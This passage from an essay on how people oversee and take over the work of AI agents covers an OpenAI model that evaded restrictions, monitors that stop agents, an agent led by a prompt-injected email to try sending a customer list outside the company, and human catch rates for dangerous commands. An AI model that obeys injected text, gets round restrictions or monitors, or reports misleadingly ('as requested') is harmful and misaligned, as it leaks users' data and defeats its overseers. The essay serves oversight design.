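OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour. During the pause, the company turned the incidents into new tests and retrained the model to remember users' instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that assesses the whole sequence of actions, because a single step may look harmless. The monitor can end a session when the model tries to get around a restriction. Users also gained better ways to follow and interrupt long sessions. OpenAI restored access only after making these changes, and kept it limited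 and monitored.

This roughly matches the conditions for return. The one large difference is that OpenAI could retrain the model, while a company that rents one can change only its tools, permissions and instructions. The account is also OpenAI's own, so it is not independent evidence that the repairs worked.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi praises the pause but objects to relying on monitoring afterwards. If a model will still break restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, patching each incident doesn't fix the underlying problem, and the model may get better at avoiding the monitor. This objection applies most strongly to the model's developer. A company using the model can accept not having found the deeper cause, as long as the agent's permissions limit the damage.

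Later events support caution. OpenAI paused training of advanced models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again after the internet access in September. Help Net Security reports that after the July attack, the company assessed each workload before letting it resume, and that many were still paused in August. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

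### How the maintenance agent's task ended

The maintenance agent's last proposal before the takeover was the email with the customer list. By then it had spent a morning merging duplicates, with the developer approving each merge. A merge moved one record's orders to another and hid the empty record. The gate created this handover record:

```
HANDOVER RECORD                                   Tuesday, 14:00

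Original request    "Please remove the duplicate customers before
                    the catalogue goes out." Sales manager, 09:10
Reason for stop     Suspected prompt injection. Message 8841 gives
                    orders to "any automated assistant". The agent
                    then addressed an email to an unknown recipient.
  Stop              No writes and no outgoing mail
  Needed first      Inspection of the mailbox and the server
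  Who can lift it   Developer
  Until then        Agent stays stopped
Completed           300 merges
Uncertain           Move orders from 2207 to 1184.
                    Sent 13:55, no answer
Proposed action     Email to check@records.example
                    Attachment: customers.csv, 40,112 rows
Affected systems    Customer and order tables, support mailbox,
                    one helper agent, one job due at 23:00
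Rollback            Merges: old values saved, script tested
                    Nightly backup: nobody has ever restored it
                    Email: none
Untrusted sources   46 support emails, including 8841
Deadline            Friday, 17:00: addresses go to the printer

UNVERIFIED, written by the agent:
"Sending the list to the verification service, as requested."
```

The rest of the week went as follows:

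| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The gate refuses all writes, cuts the agent's network access and calls the developer, who is in a meeting. |
| 14:10 | The gate calls the sales manager. She disables the agent's login with her switch but does not accept the takeover, because she cannot repair the database. |
| 14:25 | The developer reads the record, repeats the main points to the sales manager and accepts. |
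| 15:30 | She has secured the system and saved the evidence. The mail and network logs show that no customer list left the company. |
| 16:10 | She finds that the uncertain command did move the daughter's orders to the mother's record, and moves them back. |
| 17:00 | A search finds that 11 of the 300 merges joined people with different dates of birth. She reverses them. |
| Wednesday | She restores the nightly backup on another server for the first time, which takes three hours. She uses the copy to test a script for the simple cases, then runs the script on the live database. |
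| Thursday morning | A new agent run, without access to the mailbox, proposes 30 merges. She checks them by hand and finds no errors. |
| Thursday afternoon | The agent proposes the remaining 66 merges. She approves 64 and refuses two. |
| Friday, 15:00 | The sales manager sends the addresses to the printer. |

Most of the work never went back to an agent. Of the 1,599 listed records the agent had not touched, 1,420 matched another customer exactly in name, address and date of birth, so the script could merge them. Another 83 had a different date of birth and stayed as they were. Only 96, with misspelt names or missing dates, needed a person or a model to judge them.

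The developer kept reviewing each merge after the trial because 30 correct answers left too much uncertainty. The last 66 took her just over two hours, at two minutes each. She refused two merges, one between a father and son and the other between neighbours with similar names.

The takeover cost much more than the $100 assumed in the earlier calculation, because it took the developer most of three days. Some of that time went into work the company had put off, such as testing its backup. A month later, after no customer had complained, she deleted the 1,803 hidden records herself.

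The developer had approved all 11 wrong merges on Tuesday morning, when she had 300 requests to review in under five hours, or less than a minute for each. The merges were unrelated to the malicious email.

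## Whether people catch what the agent gets wrong

The most serious objection to the takeover rule is that it gives a dangerous task to a person, and people are often poor at noticing an agent's mistakes. The developer's 11 wrong approvals are an example. If she misses as much after a takeover as she did on Tuesday morning, the takeover delays the work and gives the company little protection.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

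In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in the study's environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

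The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. As Willison notes, that still leaves 11% that it would not have stopped. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
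|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and people who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

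Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side refused during the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. A clearly dangerous planted command may be easier for a classifier to catch than a real mistake. In the earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

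For the takeover rule, the study's main limitation is that testers had to notice one bad command while working on something else, and could only approve or refuse it. In a takeover, the agent has already stopped, and the person knows why and can investigate before anything else happens. The study does not show how much people would catch under those conditions.

Another experiment shows how much the catch rate depends on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

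Yan's participants had an easier task in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, the unwanted actions were common, and participants finished all 18 decisions in under two and a half minutes on average. Even so, about a third of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it.

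Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

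### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. Yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate partly to habit. When people get so used to confirmation prompts that they stop examining them, it is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

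A high approval rate can occur without fatigue. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agents have improved, or that the two figures cover different users. Neither figure covers everything the agents did. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

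The contrast with plans suggests that the same people can be critical when they have something worth judging. But a plan may arrive while the user is still thinking about the task they just described, so rejecting it may only mean that they have thought of another requirement. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of changed files are also the most informative formats, but most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its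 effects, as in Wu and colleagues' `make clean` example.

If people miss the agent's mistakes because of fatigue, fewer prompts would help. If they lack information, better prompts would help. The usage data don't show which is the cause, but people's own accounts suggest that both matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting. People probably overstate their own care in such self-reports.

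### Why monitoring fails

Engineers had this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation while a person monitors it and takes over when something goes wrong. Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder.

Citing earlier experiments on attention, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nobody can check the computer's decisions as it makes them either, because it was installed to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the faults.

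Taking over is difficult partly because skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may be a beginner again. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions and more skill than normal work. The person also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimal information.

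Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this by giving people a navigation task and varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. They most likely lost it because they had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving the program's answers. Later research is less clear. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed.

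The developer's approvals that morning resembled the passive condition, because the agent had already compared each pair of customers and reached a conclusion, and she only had to agree.

### Whether a takeover avoids these problems

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The gate applies this advice by holding the dangerous action, so nobody has to spot it among hundreds of harmless ones. The person's work begins after the stop, when they investigate.

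That work also requires the person to read the handover record, check what happened and choose what to do, rather than just click. This kind of active involvement seemed to protect people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents makes a similar distinction, with one mechanism for confirming an action and another, called return of control, for cases where a person needs to change the details or add context.

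However, giving people work to do does not guarantee that they pay attention, as Bainbridge's example of the log shows. A tired developer could skim the record, accept the task and run the deletion herself. It is plausible but unproven that people catch more errors when they take over a stopped task, since none of the studies above put them in charge of one. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the cost formula used earlier would justify a takeover only when rollback had less than about an 85% chance of working, instead of 97.6%. A company that has never tested its backup could not assume that rollback has even an 85% chance of working.

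Supporters of the rule can also argue that its three conditions are narrow, so people take over rarely and stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The routine requests among the 500 use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, even though reviewing more actions may seem safer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. These are largely the kinds of request the rule covers.

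Making takeovers rare is not enough to ensure that people catch the agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's study, people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so preventing fatigue would solve only a small part of the problem. A person who takes over twice a year will also be out of practice.

Automatic checks can filter an agent's actions before a person sees them, but how many actions are stopped depends on whether a flagged action is blocked or sent to the person to decide. If the classifier in Anthropic's study had sent the person only the commands it flagged, and the person had decided as before, 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would have been stopped, because the classifier had to flag a command and the person had to reject it. If either had been enough to stop a command, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped. People would probably be more careful if they knew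 that a classifier had flagged a command, so 13% may be too low.

Yan's experiment suggests the problem is real, though. In one version, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven. The groups were small, so the difference from 59.6% may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more careful.

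In a third version, people wrote their own rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that those rules sent back to them. A gate that only asks for consent can therefore lose much of the filter's benefit, so it should keep blocking a flagged action until somebody has investigated it.

Adding a second reviewer works well only if the two make different mistakes. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, because both miss only 4% (20% of 20%). If they always miss the same errors, the second person adds nothing. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this for a person and a classifier. If their errors had been independent, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused six, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The commands that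 got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Two employees can have the same problem if both read the agent's explanation, or if the second assumes the first has checked. The spare-parts company could have each person record a verdict before seeing the other's. It could also have them check different evidence, with the developer comparing dates of birth in the database while the sales manager phones a few of the customers.

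### Whether people should keep practising the work

Bainbridge's concern about fading skills is now disputed. Google's reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, have built AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts. It fixes minor incidents on its own, but a person must accept its proposed fixes for critical ones. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue in *AI in SRE* that as agents take over such work, artificially preserving "unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, prepare verified examples for testing them and govern what they may do.

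Papapanagiotou and colleagues make a similar case for changing code review. If agents produce four to ten times as much code, people who try to check every line will tire and start approving without reading. They therefore want people to review designs, intentions and policies before the agent writes the code. They also keep the agent that writes code separate from the one that tests or reviews it, so that the two don't share a bias.

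AWS advises companies to keep practicing the manual work, because if the agent fails completely, practice can mean a brief period of working by hand instead of a long outage. In the slide deck *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko claims that over-reliance on AI has already weakened senior engineers' skills and that junior engineers never learned those skills. The slides give no evidence, so this is only a practitioner's opinion.

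Google's own design weakens the case for giving up practice. When AI Operator cannot find the cause of an incident, or the situation is outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to a person with the history of its investigation. Engineers can also pause everything the agents are doing with a "Red Button". People therefore get the most difficult incidents without the easy ones they used to learn from. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

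Google and AWS disagree less once we consider which skills are worth keeping. Someone at the spare-parts company needs to be able to stop the agent, read its log, recognise that a mother and daughter are two customers, and restore a backup, but nobody needs to merge customer records quickly by hand. AWS's advice suits this company better because it has one developer and may go a year without a takeover, whereas Google can spread such work over many engineers and has run its agent on thousands of incidents.

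For practice, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator, which can be very simple if it only has to teach how the process normally behaves. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems. The developer could merge ten pairs of customer records by hand each month, then look for an error that a colleague has hidden in a copy of the database.

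### Measuring takeovers

A company does not have to rely on figures from other people's experiments. It can measure its own takeovers:

| Measure | What to calculate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted cases | Share of planted errors that people find | Refusing everything scores 100%, so count refused harmless cases too |
| Time to a safe stop | Time from the alarm to the last change by the agent, its helpers or its scheduled jobs | Pressing the stop button may not end every process |
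| Needless takeovers | Share of takeovers in which none of the three conditions applied | A takeover can be justified even if the agent's proposal was correct |
| Success of restores | Share of attempts that recover all the data within the planned time | Leaving out failed drills makes the backup look reliable |

Planted cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes. The spare-parts company would learn little from a command that wipes the whole server, but a case involving two relatives at the same address would test for the error its developer made. The developer should see some cases as ordinary approvals and others as complete handover records, so that the company can compare how often she catches the mistakes in each and see whether takeovers improve her judgement. As in Anthropic's study, the planted action must be unable to run, even if she approves it.

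Fifty cases give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If people find 40 of the errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. A small company would need to collect results over several months. If two people review the same cases, the company can count how many errors both miss and judge whether the second reviewer is worth the cost.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting it. In one study she cites, computer assistance made a system perform worse because people still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. The company should therefore plant few errors, reveal each one soon afterwards and leave them out of the agent's error rate.

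The slowest time to a safe stop in drills is more informative than the average, because one stop that takes an hour can do more damage than ten quick ones prevent. Someone other than the person who took over should judge which takeovers were unnecessary. If most were unnecessary, the company should correct the gate's lists or improve its detector before staff learn to expect false alarms. If there were none over a long period, the company should use planted cases to check that the gate still detects the three conditions.

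A restore counts as a success only if the staff managed it with the passwords, instructions and outside help they would have in a real emergency. If the developer had to phone a former colleague for a password, the company should record a failure and repeat the drill after fixing the problem.
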